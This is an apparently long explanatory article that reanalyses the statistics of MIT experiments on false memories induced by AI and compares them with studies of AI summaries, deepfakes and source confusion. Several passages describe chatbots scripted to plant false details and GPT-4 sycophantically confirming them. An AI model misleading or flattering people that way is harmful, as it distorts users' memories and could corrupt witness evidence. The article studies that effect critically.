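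Confidence in false memories differed significantly from the control condition only for the videos of edited photographs (P = 0.014). These videos also differed from the videos of unedited photographs (P = 0.015) and from the edited stills (P = 0.024). As with the error counts, these values seem to be uncorrected for multiple comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction would raise all three to between 0.045 and 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which the researchers name in their methods section, would leave none of them significant.

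The published values imply a P value of about 0.85 for the difference in confidence between the edited stills and the control condition. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that seeing an edited photograph, without the video, made people more confident in their false memories. Yildirim's article nevertheless claims that people who saw altered photographs were more confident in them.

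### What the witness study's score measured

Chan and colleagues calculated confidence from witnesses' seven-point answers to the critical items, without asking for a separate confidence rating. For each answer that counted as a false memory, the confidence score was the answer minus 4, the midpoint of the scale. A hesitant yes scored 1 and a "definitely yes" scored 3.

| Condition | Confidence score, same day | Confidence score, a week later |
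|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.475 | 0.684 |
| Survey form | 0.838 | 0.779 |
| Pre-scripted chatbot | 0.811 | 0.792 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.02 | 1.12 |

Chan and colleagues report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high with the generative chatbot as in the control condition (P = 0.0003). But a false memory scores at least 1 on this measure, and most of the averages in the table are below 1, so the researchers must have included zeros for people who had no false memories. The published spread and margin of error imply that about 44 people in the control condition had a confidence score on the first day. That group gave only 27 false answers, so at least 17 of those scores must have been zeros.

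In a hypothetical example, two groups have ten people each, and everyone with a false memory gives it a confidence score of 2.

| | People with a false memory | Average among those people | Average among all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3 of 10 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Group B | 7 of 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

People with false memories are equally sure of them in both groups, but group B's overall score is more than twice as high because more of its members have false memories. This means the score partly repeats the count of false memories.

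This could explain the whole difference in the witness study. Based on the published averages and spreads, between 14 and 21 of the 50 people in the control condition had at least one false memory, compared with at least 35 of the 50 who talked to the generative chatbot. If the few people without a confidence score had no false memories, average confidence among people with at least one false memory was between 1.0 and 1.5 in the control condition and between 1.0 and 1.4 in the generative condition. The generative chatbot may have made people more confident in each false memory, made them less confident, or had no effect, and the raw data could show which.

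Even on the flawed score, users of the generative chatbot did not differ detectably on the first day from users of the survey form (P = 0.33) or the pre-scripted chatbot (P = 0.19). (The paper's text attaches these values to other pairs, but the pairings in its supplementary table fit the averages.) Chan and colleagues attribute the higher confidence partly to GPT-4's detailed feedback and partly to sycophancy. The form gave no feedback and could not flatter anyone, yet its users also scored significantly higher than the control group (P = 0.010). A score that rises whenever more people have false memories would produce this pattern.

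It could also explain why the control group's confidence score rose significantly over the following week (P = 0.003). The group's number of false answers rose from 27 to 50 over the same period. If more people now had at least one false memory, the score would have risen without anyone becoming more confident.

After a week, the generative chatbot's users scored higher on confidence than the pre-scripted chatbot's users (P = 0.034), although the two groups' numbers of false memories did not differ reliably (P = 0.10). This result is harder to dismiss than the others. GPT-4's confirmations could well have had this effect, since confirmation from a human interviewer made people more confident in their false memories in Zaragoza's 2001 experiment. But the zeros affect this comparison too, and the researchers had not registered a prediction about confidence.

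### Did the photograph study include the same zeros?

The photograph scale starts at 1, so an average of 4.54 doesn't show whether it includes any zeros. Pataranutaporn and colleagues don't explain in the preprint how they scored people who made no errors on the 12 pictures, and they don't seem to have made their data public.

However, the spreads are suspicious because they are widest in the two groups that made the fewest errors. Judging by the control group's error counts, roughly four to seven of its members probably made none. If five of them received a zero, the others would have averaged about 5.0 with a spread of about 1.4, much like the groups that saw edited pictures. At least part of the difference could also have an innocent explanation, since the average for someone who makes one error is based on a single rating, and such averages vary more than those based on four or five.

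Judging by the published test results, the analysis probably included people who made no errors. Leaving them out would have removed several members of the control group and hardly anyone from the group that watched videos of edited pictures. A rough calculation suggests that the overall test statistic and the pairwise P values are consistent only if the groups stayed about equal in size. The most obvious score for people without errors is zero, since they had none to rate.

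That inference relies on rounded figures, so it doesn't settle the question. If it is right, the gap between the control group and the group that watched videos of edits shrinks from 0.9 points to about 0.4, and the gap between the control group and the group that saw edited stills disappears. The conference version repeats the 1.19 figure in its abstract.

The researchers also checked the 12 pictures that were the same for everyone and found that the groups were about equally confident in their errors (P = 0.78). This doesn't settle the question either, because the groups also made about the same number of errors on those pictures, so any zeros would have affected all four averages equally.

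### Were people as sure of false memories as of true ones?

In the witness study, people who had talked to the generative chatbot were much less confident in their false memories than in their true ones. Their confidence in true memories averaged 2.26 on the same three-point scale, while the published data put their average for false memories at about 1.4 at most. Confidence in true memories did not differ significantly between conditions, with averages from 2.14 to 2.28 (P = 0.13), and a week later it had fallen slightly in all four. The comparison between true and false memories is a little unfair because many of the ordinary questions, such as whether someone leapt over the counter, may have been easier. Still, the typical false memory in this experiment seems to have been closer to a hesitant yes than to a firm conviction.

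The photograph study's results are more worrying. Confidence in right answers did not differ significantly between the groups (P = 0.17). Pataranutaporn and colleagues also calculated a combined score by adding up each person's confidence in right answers, subtracting their confidence in wrong ones and ignoring unsure answers. The average score was 32.1 in the control group, 24.8 for videos of unedited pictures, 15.8 for edited stills and 3.0 for videos of edited pictures. Combined with the error counts, these scores imply an average confidence in right answers of about 5.4 in every group.

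People who watched videos of edited pictures were therefore about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, at roughly 5.4 for both. In the control group, confidence was about 0.4 to 0.9 points lower for wrong answers, depending on how the zeros are treated. This estimate is rough because it assumes that people with many errors use the scale in the same way as everyone else. If it holds, the videos largely removed the small difference in confidence that might have helped people recognise their errors. That would matter more than the 1.19 ratio, and the researchers could easily test it.

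In the article experiment, by contrast, Hedrih reports that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident in their true memories than people in the honest conditions, and that their confidence in what they recalled was the lowest of all the groups that received a summary or a conversation. Pataranutaporn likewise told Flam that misled participants had less confidence in the true information they remembered. Neither account gives a separate result for false memories, and the abstract does not mention confidence. A general loss of confidence is itself harmful, because misled readers may start to doubt things they remember correctly, but it doesn't support the claim that AI makes people overconfident.

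In December 2025, Loftus and other colleagues published *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the misinformation effect. It describes the false memories in the photograph and witness experiments without mentioning how confident people were in them.

### When does a witness's confidence signal accuracy?

Confidence matters in court because jurors tend to believe a witness who seems sure. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reviewed the research on witnesses who pick a suspect out of a lineup. By then, DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States since 1989, and mistaken identification had played a part in more than 70% of them. In all such cases that the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined, the mistaken witnesses were highly confident at trial. Several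 American courts concluded that confidence is a poor indicator of accuracy, and some now discourage juries from relying on it.

Wixted and Wells argue that this goes too far. Most of the mistaken witnesses had been unsure when they first identified the suspect, and became confident only later. One of them was Jennifer Thompson, who identified Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her. She first looked at his photograph for almost five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." The police then gave her feedback that supported her choice, and by the trial in 1985 she was certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

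According to Wixted and Wells, witnesses who make an identification with high confidence on the first test of memory are usually right if the lineup is fair, the officer in charge does not influence them, and someone records their confidence immediately. Low confidence on the first test is a warning sign under any conditions. Confidence expressed later, after other people have had a chance to influence the witness, is much less informative.

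Their paper drew several replies. *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message* (Mickes, Clark and Gronlund, 2017) describes a slow but steady change in how researchers and the justice system view a witness's confidence at the first identification. Other memory researchers accept that initial confidence is a better guide to accuracy than people once thought, at least in some settings, but object that some of its advocates are too sure of their conclusions. The dispute is mainly about how far to trust a confident first identification, and it offers little support for trusting a witness's confidence after someone has misled them.

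Every memory test in the MIT experiments came after the false information, so none met the conditions that Wixted and Wells set. Their findings are also about recognising faces, which may work differently from remembering a knife or a backpack. But the published conversation about the tattoo resembles Thompson's case, because the witness doubted the detail at first and later reported having seen it. A court that heard only the later answer would not know about the doubt, though a chatbot that saves its conversations would preserve the first answer.

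The experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues could not show whether false material makes an unsure person more confident. That would have required asking the same people before and after, but participants rated their confidence only once, after seeing the second set of pictures. Pataranutaporn and colleagues nevertheless write in their preprint that the experiment shows how false material can inflate the confidence of someone who was unsure at first. They cite the case of Steve Titus, who was convicted of rape in 1980 after a hesitant identification had become confident by the trial.

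For a court, the share of "definitely yes" answers that were wrong in each condition would be more useful than average confidence. Suppose a misleading interview doubles the number of false details a witness reports but leaves the witness equally sure of each one. Average confidence stays the same, but the jury hears twice as many confident errors. The experiments may well have had this effect, since people made more errors without any sign that they were much less sure of each one. Chan and colleagues have not published the share of "definitely yes" answers that were wrong, but anyone could calculate it from their data.

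## How do the chatbot effects compare with the photograph effects?

On its project page, the MIT Media Lab reports that the generative chatbot caused over three times as many false memories as its control condition, and that the edited pictures and videos caused up to twice as many as theirs. The experiments don't establish whether a misleading conversation does more harm than a doctored picture, because which effect is larger depends on the measure, and the experiments differed in much more than the medium. They also leave open Chan and colleagues' suggestion that AI systems able to produce images, video and sound as well as text could have an even more profound effect on memory.

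| | Witness interviews | Photographs | Article discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original material | Silent robbery video, two and a half minutes | 24 photographs, two minutes in all | One article |
| Form of the false information | False details inside questions, backed up by GPT-4's replies | Unannounced changes to pictures, shown as stills or videos | False details in a summary or a conversation |
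| Critical items | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Time of the test | Minutes after the interview, and again a week later | Same session, after the second set of pictures | Same session, after the summary or conversation |
| Answer scale | 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), with anything above 4 counted as false | Agree, disagree or unsure | Yes, no or unsure |
| Control error rate | 10.8% | 18.9% | Not in the abstract |
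| Highest error rate | 36.4% (generative chatbot) | 38.7% (videos of edited photographs) | Not in the abstract (misleading chatbot) |

Pataranutaporn and colleagues rank the article conditions in their abstract but give no rates, so only the other two experiments can be compared numerically. If the ratio of 2.92 in *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* is right, the ratio for the misleading chatbot in the article experiment falls between those from the other two experiments. The ratio alone isn't enough to calculate a gap in percentage points or a standardised difference.

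### The order depends on the measure

Neither the witness paper nor the photograph preprint reports a standardised difference, so the last row of this table is a new calculation from their published averages and spreads.

| Measure | Generative chatbot, same day | Generative chatbot, a week later | Videos of edited photographs | Edited photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical items answered wrongly | 36.4% | 36.8% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
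| Extra errors per person, compared with control | 1.3 of 5 | 0.8 of 5 | 2.4 of 12 | 1.5 of 12 |
| Ratio to control | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.05 | 1.7 |
| Percentage points above control | 25.6 | 16.4 | 19.8 | 12.5 |
| Standardised difference from control | 1.19 | 0.70 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

In same-day tests, the chatbot increased false memories more than the videos did, both as a ratio and in percentage points. The error rate was slightly higher with the videos. The videos also led to many more extra errors per person, because they contained more false details. The interviews took 10 to 20 minutes, whereas 24 five-second clips last two minutes, so the videos produced at least nine times as many extra errors per minute if people watched each clip once.

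The chatbot's ratio is large in part because the witness study's control group made few errors. For the videos to match that ratio, viewers would have had to answer almost 64% of the critical items wrongly, far more than any group did in either study. Comparing percentage points avoids this problem, and the chatbot's lead is much smaller on that measure.

A standardised difference is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. In the witness study, the averages were 1.82 and 0.54 false memories, a gap of 1.28. The standard deviations were 1.24 and 0.877, which give a typical spread of 1.07 (the square root of the average of their squares) and a standardised difference of 1.19. In the photograph study, the gap between the edited videos and the control condition was 19.8 percentage points and the typical spread was 16.7, which also gives 1.19. For the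 edited stills, the gap was 12.5 points and the spread was 15.1, which gives 0.83.

The two effects tie at 1.19 partly because the chatbot test had five questions and the video test had 12. With tests of equal length, the chatbot's effect would probably have been larger. One lucky or unlucky answer moves a person's score by 20 percentage points on a five-question test, but by about eight on a 12-question test. Luck therefore spread out the chatbot witnesses' scores more, and a wider spread makes the standardised difference smaller. If all the questions in a test were equally hard, a 12-question test would have raised the chatbot's figure to about 1.5, and a five-question test would have lowered the videos' figure to about 0.9.

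The chatbot's larger effect could be due to chance. A rough calculation gives a P value of about 0.08 for the difference between the two ratios and about 0.3 for the difference between the two percentage-point gaps. The two standardised differences are about equal, but each has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the true effects could differ by more than half a standard deviation in either direction.

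### What prevents a direct contest

Larger samples would shrink these margins, but the comparison would still be unfair, partly because only the photograph study showed its control group the true material a second time. If Chan and colleagues had shown their control group the video again, its members would probably have made fewer errors, and the published ratio would have been higher without any change in the chatbot.

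Comparisons within each study are cleaner, but they measure different things. The photograph study compares people who saw edited pictures with people who saw unedited ones in the same format. The standardised difference is 0.83 for stills and 0.81 for videos, and it measures the effect of the false details. The witness study has no such comparison, because every witness the researchers questioned got the same five false premises. The generative chatbot differs from the pre-scripted one by 0.38, but that is the effect of GPT-4's replies on top of false premises that both groups had already read, so 0.38 and 0.83 don't show that pictures are twice as powerful.

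The answer options differed between the experiments, but this matters less than one might expect. Participants in the photograph and article experiments could say they were unsure. The witnesses could instead choose the midpoint of the scale, which didn't count as a false memory. In the photograph study, "unsure" made up about 15% of the control group's answers to critical items and about 18% of the answers from people who watched videos of edited pictures. If participants had been forced to choose in those cases and had guessed wrong half the time, the error rates would have been 26% and 47%. The gap would have grown only from 20 points to 21, although the ratio would have dropped to 1.8. Chan and colleagues do not report how often witnesses chose the midpoint. A tendency to say yes could also have inflated the witnesses' counts, but not those in the photograph test, where Pataranutaporn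 and colleagues balanced questions about added and removed details.

A more serious problem is that the false details reached people in very different ways. The chatbot put each one in a question the witness had to answer, then often confirmed it. In the photograph study, nobody pointed out the stop sign, and some people may not have noticed it. Feedback alone could account for much of the chatbot's effect. In a passage from *The Atlantic* reproduced by the Association for Psychological Science, Loftus explains that commenting on people's answers influences them, and that positive comments make them more likely to accept an answer whether it is true or false. An app could also show an edited picture with a caption confirming that it matches the evidence, but we can't tell from the photograph study how well that would work.

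The original material was different too. A robbery is a single story, so a person who has followed it can reject some false details because they don't fit, whereas 24 unrelated photographs shown for five seconds each have no story to check details against. The photograph test did show people the picture again with the key detail masked, which could have reminded them of either version, while the witnesses had only a written question. Error rates depend heavily on the material and the test. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people incorporated 77% of the false words a social robot gave them before a recognition test. That is twice the generative chatbot's rate, but single words are easy to mix up, so the difference isn't evidence that the robot was twice as misleading.

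Chan and colleagues describe a 2017 analysis by Alan Scoboria and others of 423 memory reports from eight studies that had tried to implant an entire false event. Scoboria's team scored all the reports by the same system and found that about 30% of people had formed a false memory. The rate rose to 46% when the suggestion included details from the person's own life, asked them to imagine the event, and came without a photograph of it. A strong effect evidently doesn't require a photograph, and adding one may even weaken it, perhaps because it leaves people less to imagine. But the higher rate reflects all three features together, and the original studies may have differed in other ways. They also tested memories of people's own pasts, while the Media Lab experiments used material such as a stranger's wedding or a robbery on a screen.

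### How long do the effects last?

Only the witness study tested people again after a week. By then, the chatbot's ratio had fallen to 1.8 and its standardised difference to 0.70, both below the same-session figures for videos of edited pictures. Nobody knows what the video figures would have been after a week, so this comparison doesn't show that pictures have the more lasting effect. Part of the chatbot's decline probably came from the first memory test, which had exposed the control group to the false details.

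Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that they did not examine how long the false memories last or how well they resist correction. As in the article experiment, a delay could reduce or increase the errors, depending on whether people forgot the false detail itself or only where they had seen it. A lasting effect is plausible, because the doctored videos in Nash, Wade and Lindsay's 2009 experiment distorted people's memories two weeks later. But those were memories of people's own actions, and the test conditions were quite different.

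The researchers also expect longer or repeated exposure to strengthen the effect of edited pictures, and they cite their own witness study among the evidence. In that study, each person had a single interview and the researchers did not deliberately vary its length, so it provides little support for that expectation.

### Susceptibility across the studies

The experiments seem to differ on who had the most false memories. In the photograph study, younger people had more, and familiarity with AI filters made no detectable difference. In the witness study, age made no detectable difference, but people with more experience of AI had more false memories and people with more experience of chatbots had fewer.

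The two studies probably don't disagree about age. Older people made fewer errors in both, but the result was statistically significant only in the photograph study (P = 0.010, against P = 0.29 in the witness study). If Chan and colleagues used an ordinary linear regression, which their paper leaves unclear, the two estimates are nearly identical, at about 0.26 percentage points fewer errors on the critical items for each additional year of age. The witness study's estimate is less precise. Combining the two results with equal weight gives a P value of about 0.01, which is no stronger evidence than the photograph study alone.

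The studies asked different questions about experience with AI. The photograph study did not ask about chatbots or AI in general, and someone who often uses photo filters may never have talked to a chatbot. Its results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the witness study's odd pair of findings about experience. The witness study was also the only one to ask about interest in crime, and unlike the other two experiments, it did not measure distrust of official information.

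Education is the only characteristic that may be related to false memory in the same direction in all three experiments. More educated people had slightly more false memories in the witness study (P = 0.30) and the photograph study (P = 0.39), and *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* reports the same for the article experiment. Combining the two published P values gives about 0.18, so chance could easily explain the result. Neither published regression tested whether any group is easier to mislead, so even a solid relationship would not show that more educated people are.

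### An experiment that would compare the media fairly

The article experiment compares conversation with text, and the photograph study compares still images with videos, but neither compares words with pictures. A fair comparison would present the same false details about the same event by chat, text, still image and video.

A short staged film would be a good starting point, because it can supply stills, clips and facts to describe in words. The researchers would pick 12 details that people notice about equally often and prepare a false version of each, with as many removals as additions. After people watched the film, the researchers would randomly assign each of them to one of the four media. They would tell every group that the new material came from a second camera, so that no medium seemed more authoritative than another.

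Each person would get a false version of four details, the true version of another four, and nothing about the last four. The details would rotate between these roles from person to person. Researchers could then measure how much a false version harms memory compared with both a second look at the truth and no second look, which would remove the problem with the control groups. Everyone would answer the same questions, which would include an "unsure" option and have "yes" as the right answer half of the time. Half of each group would take the test immediately, and the other half would take their first test a week later, so that an earlier test could not affect the later result.

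A direct comparison would have to vary feedback separately. Half of the chatbot's users would get replies confirming the false details, and half would get neutral replies. Half of the texts and pictures would carry the same confirming sentence as a note or caption. If the chatbot no longer produced more false memories than the texts and pictures once they included that sentence, its larger effect would be due to the confirmation rather than the conversation.

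The hardest choice is how much exposure to allow. Researchers could show every false detail once, for the same number of seconds, to learn which medium misleads people more per mention. But chatbots don't normally mention a detail only once, and people spend longer in a conversation than on a photograph. Letting each group use its medium naturally would show how much harm each does in ordinary use, which is the more practical question. Ideally the experiment would do both. Researchers should also ask people, after the memory test, what they noticed in the second set of material, because if nobody saw the stop sign, the result would be weak evidence about how strongly pictures mislead.

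Such an experiment would need more than 2,100 people, compared with 580 in the three MIT experiments together. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two media takes about 175 people in each group, or about 270 with a strict correction for the six possible pairs, and testing four media on two dates would take eight groups. Varying feedback or exposure would require still more people. A smaller study could start with the missing comparison, between a written account and an edited still, on the same day, with about 350 people.

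## Do studies by other groups find the same?

The same four researchers worked on all three MIT papers, so any weakness in how they plant false details or analyse the answers could affect all three. Researchers elsewhere have studied similar questions with other materials and methods, and their results support the basic finding that people pick up false details from AI-made material and then report them as part of what they saw. Their results give much less support to the idea that video is especially misleading, and none of these researchers compared a conversation with a written text.

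### How often do AI summaries go wrong on their own?

The MIT researchers instructed their chatbots to mislead people, so their results can't show how often an ordinary AI system would supply a false detail. Mattea Sim and Tadayoshi Kohno of Georgetown University and Yael Eiger of the University of Washington started with that question in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. They posted the paper on 23 September 2026, and a conference on AI and ethics in Malmö accepted a shorter version for October.

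SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports on a study in which OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite described two animated clips of a road accident, made with the software behind the game Grand Theft Auto V. In each 25-second clip, a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. The only meaningful difference is the road sign, a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other. Each system described each clip five times, giving 20 summaries. The prompt specified at least 300 words of factual, neutral description, without speculation or invented facts.

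Every summary contained between seven and 21 errors. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the 19 central details the researchers had listed in advance.

| Type of error | Share of the 20 summaries |
|---|---|
| Left something out | 100% |
| Did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian | 95% |
| Described a minor detail wrongly | 90% |
| Described a central detail wrongly | 65% |
| Added something that was not in the clip | 60% |

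According to one summary, the pedestrian moved slightly but never stepped into the road. Other summaries added pedestrians, vehicles or erratic driving. The prompt had expressly ruled out all of this.

These figures are a poor guide to how often AI summaries go wrong in general. The two clips are almost identical, so the researchers in effect tested two systems on one event with one prompt, as they largely acknowledge. Eiger told Neuroscience News that the poor quality of the summaries surprised her, given how far AI has come. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model designed to be fast and cheap, and a larger one might do better. The 300-word minimum may also have encouraged padding, but it can't explain the missing collision. AI systems often process only a sample of a video's frames, so they may have missed the brief impact, but the pedestrian's fall should have been a strong clue.

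Eiger also worries that police departments may be using video summaries without rigorous testing. According to SmarterArticles, officers in several American states already file reports that software has drafted from body-camera recordings. That software works from the audio, so its error rate could be quite different from that for a silent animation.

### A wrong road sign, a day or two later

In the second part of the study, Sim and colleagues tested how a false detail in a summary affects the memory of someone who saw the event. Neuroscience News reports 331 participants, while other press accounts report 328. Both figures are correct, as Khusainov (2026) explains in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* on the Russian site Medical Insider. The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific. Of the 360 who started the experiment, 331 finished both sessions,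 and 328 remained in the main analysis after the attention checks.

Participants watched one of the two clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it that named either the right road sign or the wrong one. The researchers told a random half that an AI had written the summary, and the rest that a professional transcriber had. They had made all the summaries by editing the same ChatGPT text. Participants then answered 12 questions about the clip, each with two possible answers. The only critical question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign.

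Of those who read the accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one. The gap is about 39 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly ten, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Participants remembered the rest of the clip well, answering 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly on average. Nearly all of them (96.6%) knew that the accident had happened in daylight, which the summary did not mention.

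The result is strong evidence that a false detail in an AI-written summary changes what people report. It is weaker evidence of how much the false detail reduced accuracy, because the comparison group had just read the right answer. The photograph study has a similar problem, since its control group saw the true pictures twice. If the accurate summary raised accuracy as much as the misleading one lowered it, about 64% of people would have chosen the right sign without either summary, and the misleading summary would account for a drop of 19 points instead of 39.

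On the same assumption, only about 28% of participants remembered the sign, since guessing alone gives 50%. SmarterArticles concludes that misled participants had replaced part of their memory with the version they had read. That may be true of some, but many others may have had no memory of the sign to replace. McCloskey and Zaragoza raised this objection to Loftus's early experiments, and it applies particularly to a question that offers only the true sign and the false one. In 1985, they addressed it by offering the original detail alongside a new one that nobody had mentioned. If misled participants then choose the original as often as participants who were not misled, the false detail has probably not damaged their memory of it.

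The timing probably made the effect larger. The accident and the switched signs follow a 1978 series of experiments in which Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed slides of a similar accident to 1,242 participants. They found that misleading information reduced accuracy more when people received it just before the test than straight after the event. Sim and colleagues used the later timing, so their participants had a day or two to forget the sign and then took the test with the wrong one fresh in their minds. In the MIT experiments, by contrast, participants encountered the false details within minutes of the original material. A long gap is realistic for a witness or police officer who reads a report the next day.

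The misleading summary in MIT's article experiment had no statistically significant effect, and the small groups only partly explain this. The gap in the road-sign experiment is about 0.9 standard deviations, and the article experiment would probably have detected a gap that large even with 36 people per group. The article summary therefore seems to have had a weaker effect. This may be because its readers had seen the original only minutes earlier and could answer "unsure", whereas everyone in the road-sign experiment had to pick a sign. The road-sign experiment still shows that a false detail can have a large effect on people's answers without any conversation.

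### The planted error was not the usual kind of error

The study found that AI systems make many mistakes in summaries and that mistakes in summaries distort memory. These findings don't show that ordinary AI summaries distort memory on a large scale, because the researchers planted the wrong sign themselves. They chose one of ChatGPT's better summaries and replaced the passages about the sign, because they needed two versions that differed only in that detail.

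The most common error in the first part also differed in type. Nearly all the summaries left out the collision, which gives readers no false detail to absorb. Probably few people who had watched a car hit a pedestrian would forget it because a summary didn't mention it. Repeated summaries might let the unmentioned parts of an event fade from memory, but the experiment did not test this. The 65% of summaries with a wrong central detail are closer to what participants read, though a wrong direction of travel might be more or less convincing than a wrong sign.

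A simple follow-up would give people the original 20 summaries, with their errors, and test them on every incorrect detail. This would measure how much harm these systems do when nobody intends any, which neither the MIT group nor Sim and colleagues have done.

### Does it matter whether people think an AI wrote it?

Among people who read the misleading summary, 46.3% of those who thought an AI had written it chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a person had. With about 80 people in each group, the three-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the AI label could have made people up to 18 points more accurate or up to 12 points less. The label clearly did not remove the summary's effect, but it may have reduced it. The experiment is too small to support the report in Neuroscience News that knowing about the AI "offered zero cognitive defense".

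The labels also didn't warn people that the summary could be wrong. They named an AI system or a professional transcriber, both sources that people might reasonably trust. The result therefore shows that people did not treat the AI as much less reliable than the transcriber. A notice that AI summaries often contain errors could have a different effect, although Nash's results with labelled photographs are discouraging.

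Labels also seem to make little difference when the material is accurate. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on how well people recall facts from historical summaries. People who read AI-written summaries remembered more than people who read human-written ones, whether or not they knew an AI had written them. The experiments tested learning rather than memory of witnessed events, but the results fit the idea that people remember what a text contains without giving much weight to its author.

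Sim and colleagues also checked whether trust in AI or frequent chatbot use changed how strongly the misleading summary affected people, and found no significant relationship. According to Khusainov, this tested whether the effect differed between people, which the published MIT regressions did not do. The result doesn't support the witness study's odd pair of findings about experience with AI, though Khusainov rightly adds that a null result in one experiment doesn't prove that such attitudes never matter.

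### Does fake video mislead people more than text?

The MIT photograph study had no group that received the false details in words. Before the MIT group released its first preprint, Gillian Murphy, a psychologist at University College Cork, had run an experiment with Flynn (2021) that showed people invented news stories as plain text, text with a photograph, or a deepfake video. The experiment measured whether people reported remembering the event and how vivid the memory was, according to *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), a review of 22 papers. Many people reported remembering events after seeing a deepfake of them. But deepfakes did not reliably produce more false memories than the simpler formats, according to *Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023).

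*Face/Off* describes an experiment in which 436 participants, with an average age of 25, thought they were giving opinions on recent film remakes. Each was asked about four real remakes and two invented ones. The invented remakes included *The Matrix* with Will Smith and *The Shining* with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. All six films came with a short written description, and three also came with a clip. For the invented remakes, the clips were deepfakes made by YouTube and Reddit users.

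On average, 49% of people reported a memory of an invented remake, and many remembered it as better than the original film. Deepfakes were no more effective than written descriptions at producing these false memories.

The 49% can't be compared with the MIT error rates, because Murphy and colleagues counted much weaker answers as memories. They recorded a false memory if someone said they had seen the whole remake, seen clips or trailers, or merely heard of it. People who had just watched the clip in the survey could truthfully say they had seen a clip, and those who had just read the description could truthfully say they had heard of the film. The researchers also never asked about an invented remake without first describing it, so there is no control rate to subtract.

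The comparison between formats is more useful, since the same generous rule applied to both. It seems to conflict with the MIT group's claim that video amplifies false memories, but the evidence for that claim was weak. Videos of edited photographs produced seven percentage points more errors than the edited stills, and chance could explain the difference. If about half of the invented remakes in Murphy's experiment came with clips, its margin of error was also around seven points. The experiment makes a large advantage for video over text unlikely, but it could easily have missed a seven-point one.

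The clips also served different purposes in the two experiments. People had already read in the description that Will Smith starred in a remake of *The Matrix*, so the clip only illustrated that claim. In the MIT photograph study, the picture or video was the only source of the false detail. The two studies do not show whether a written sentence claiming that there was a stop sign on the corner would have worked just as well, or whether people would have dismissed it.

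Some older experiments found a clear advantage for video. When researchers asked people to sign a statement that they had witnessed cheating, those who had watched a doctored video signed far more often than those who had only heard about it. Murphy and colleagues cite another experiment in which people who saw doctored footage of themselves cheating were more likely to believe that they had cheated. In both experiments the video looked like proof of what had happened when the participants were present, whereas a clip from a film remake is not evidence of anything its viewer did or saw. Video may therefore add most when people take it as evidence about their own past, and little when it repeats a claim already believable in words.

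Psychologists have also led people to remember invented political events related to the Irish abortion referendum, Brexit and the Capitol riot, without using deepfakes. Murphy's experiments are now several years old, and viewers may find today's AI video more convincing than face swaps made by hobbyists. But if a plain sentence is already enough to create a false memory, greater realism can add only a limited effect.

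### Forgetting which ideas were one's own

AI can also confuse people's memories without giving them false information. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), researchers in Bayreuth and at Aalto University in Finland, tested whether people remember which parts of their work came from a chatbot. Their paper, *The AI Memory Gap*, appeared at the CHI conference in April 2026.

The 184 participants each worked on eight problems, such as how to deal with plastic waste in the ocean. They listed five ideas for each problem in a few keywords, and later wrote a sentence about each idea. They worked on some ideas alone and others with a chatbot, and did the same for the sentences, so everyone tried all four combinations. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it and, if so, whether the idea and the sentence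 had each come from them alone or from working with the AI.

People were best at naming the source of an idea when they had done everything themselves. The odds of a correct answer were 95% lower when the AI had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, and 86% lower when they had supplied the idea and the AI had written the sentence. When the AI had helped with both steps, the odds fell less than these two figures would suggest.

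A 95% drop in the odds of being right means a smaller percentage drop in accuracy. If people were right about 90% of the ideas they had developed alone, their odds of being right would be nine to one. Lowering those odds by 95% would leave an accuracy of about 31%, and lowering them by 86% would leave about 56%. These figures are illustrations, but they show that the effect was large.

Answering "mine" whenever in doubt would explain only some of the errors. It would produce many wrong answers about the AI's ideas but right answers about people's own ideas, and accuracy also fell sharply on people's own ideas when the AI had written the sentence. People therefore seem to have confused the sources. They were less confident when AI had been involved, but still overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

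Mistaking a chatbot's idea for one's own differs from having a false memory of an event, such as remembering a getaway car when there was none. A participant who makes this mistake is right that the idea came up in the session and wrong only about who thought of it. These participants also hadn't been given any false information. The MIT article experiment falls between the two, since its participants had seen the false claims but attributed them to the article instead of the chatbot.

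All three mistakes can come from a failure of source monitoring, so the experiment supports the explanation that the MIT researchers favour. It also shows that memory of the source can fade within a week in an ordinary task. A false memory of a robbery could help to convict someone, whereas confusion over ideas mainly affects credit and disclosure, for example when a journal asks an author months later which passages an AI wrote. People can take credit for the AI's ideas or give it credit for their own.

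Zindulka and colleagues did not include a human partner, so their experiment can't show that AI is worse than a colleague in this respect. Earlier research they cite found that people working in groups also claim others' ideas without realising it. In one study, people alternated between solving word puzzles themselves and copying an experimenter's sentences, and later misattributed a large share of the material.

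### Has anyone repeated the MIT experiments?

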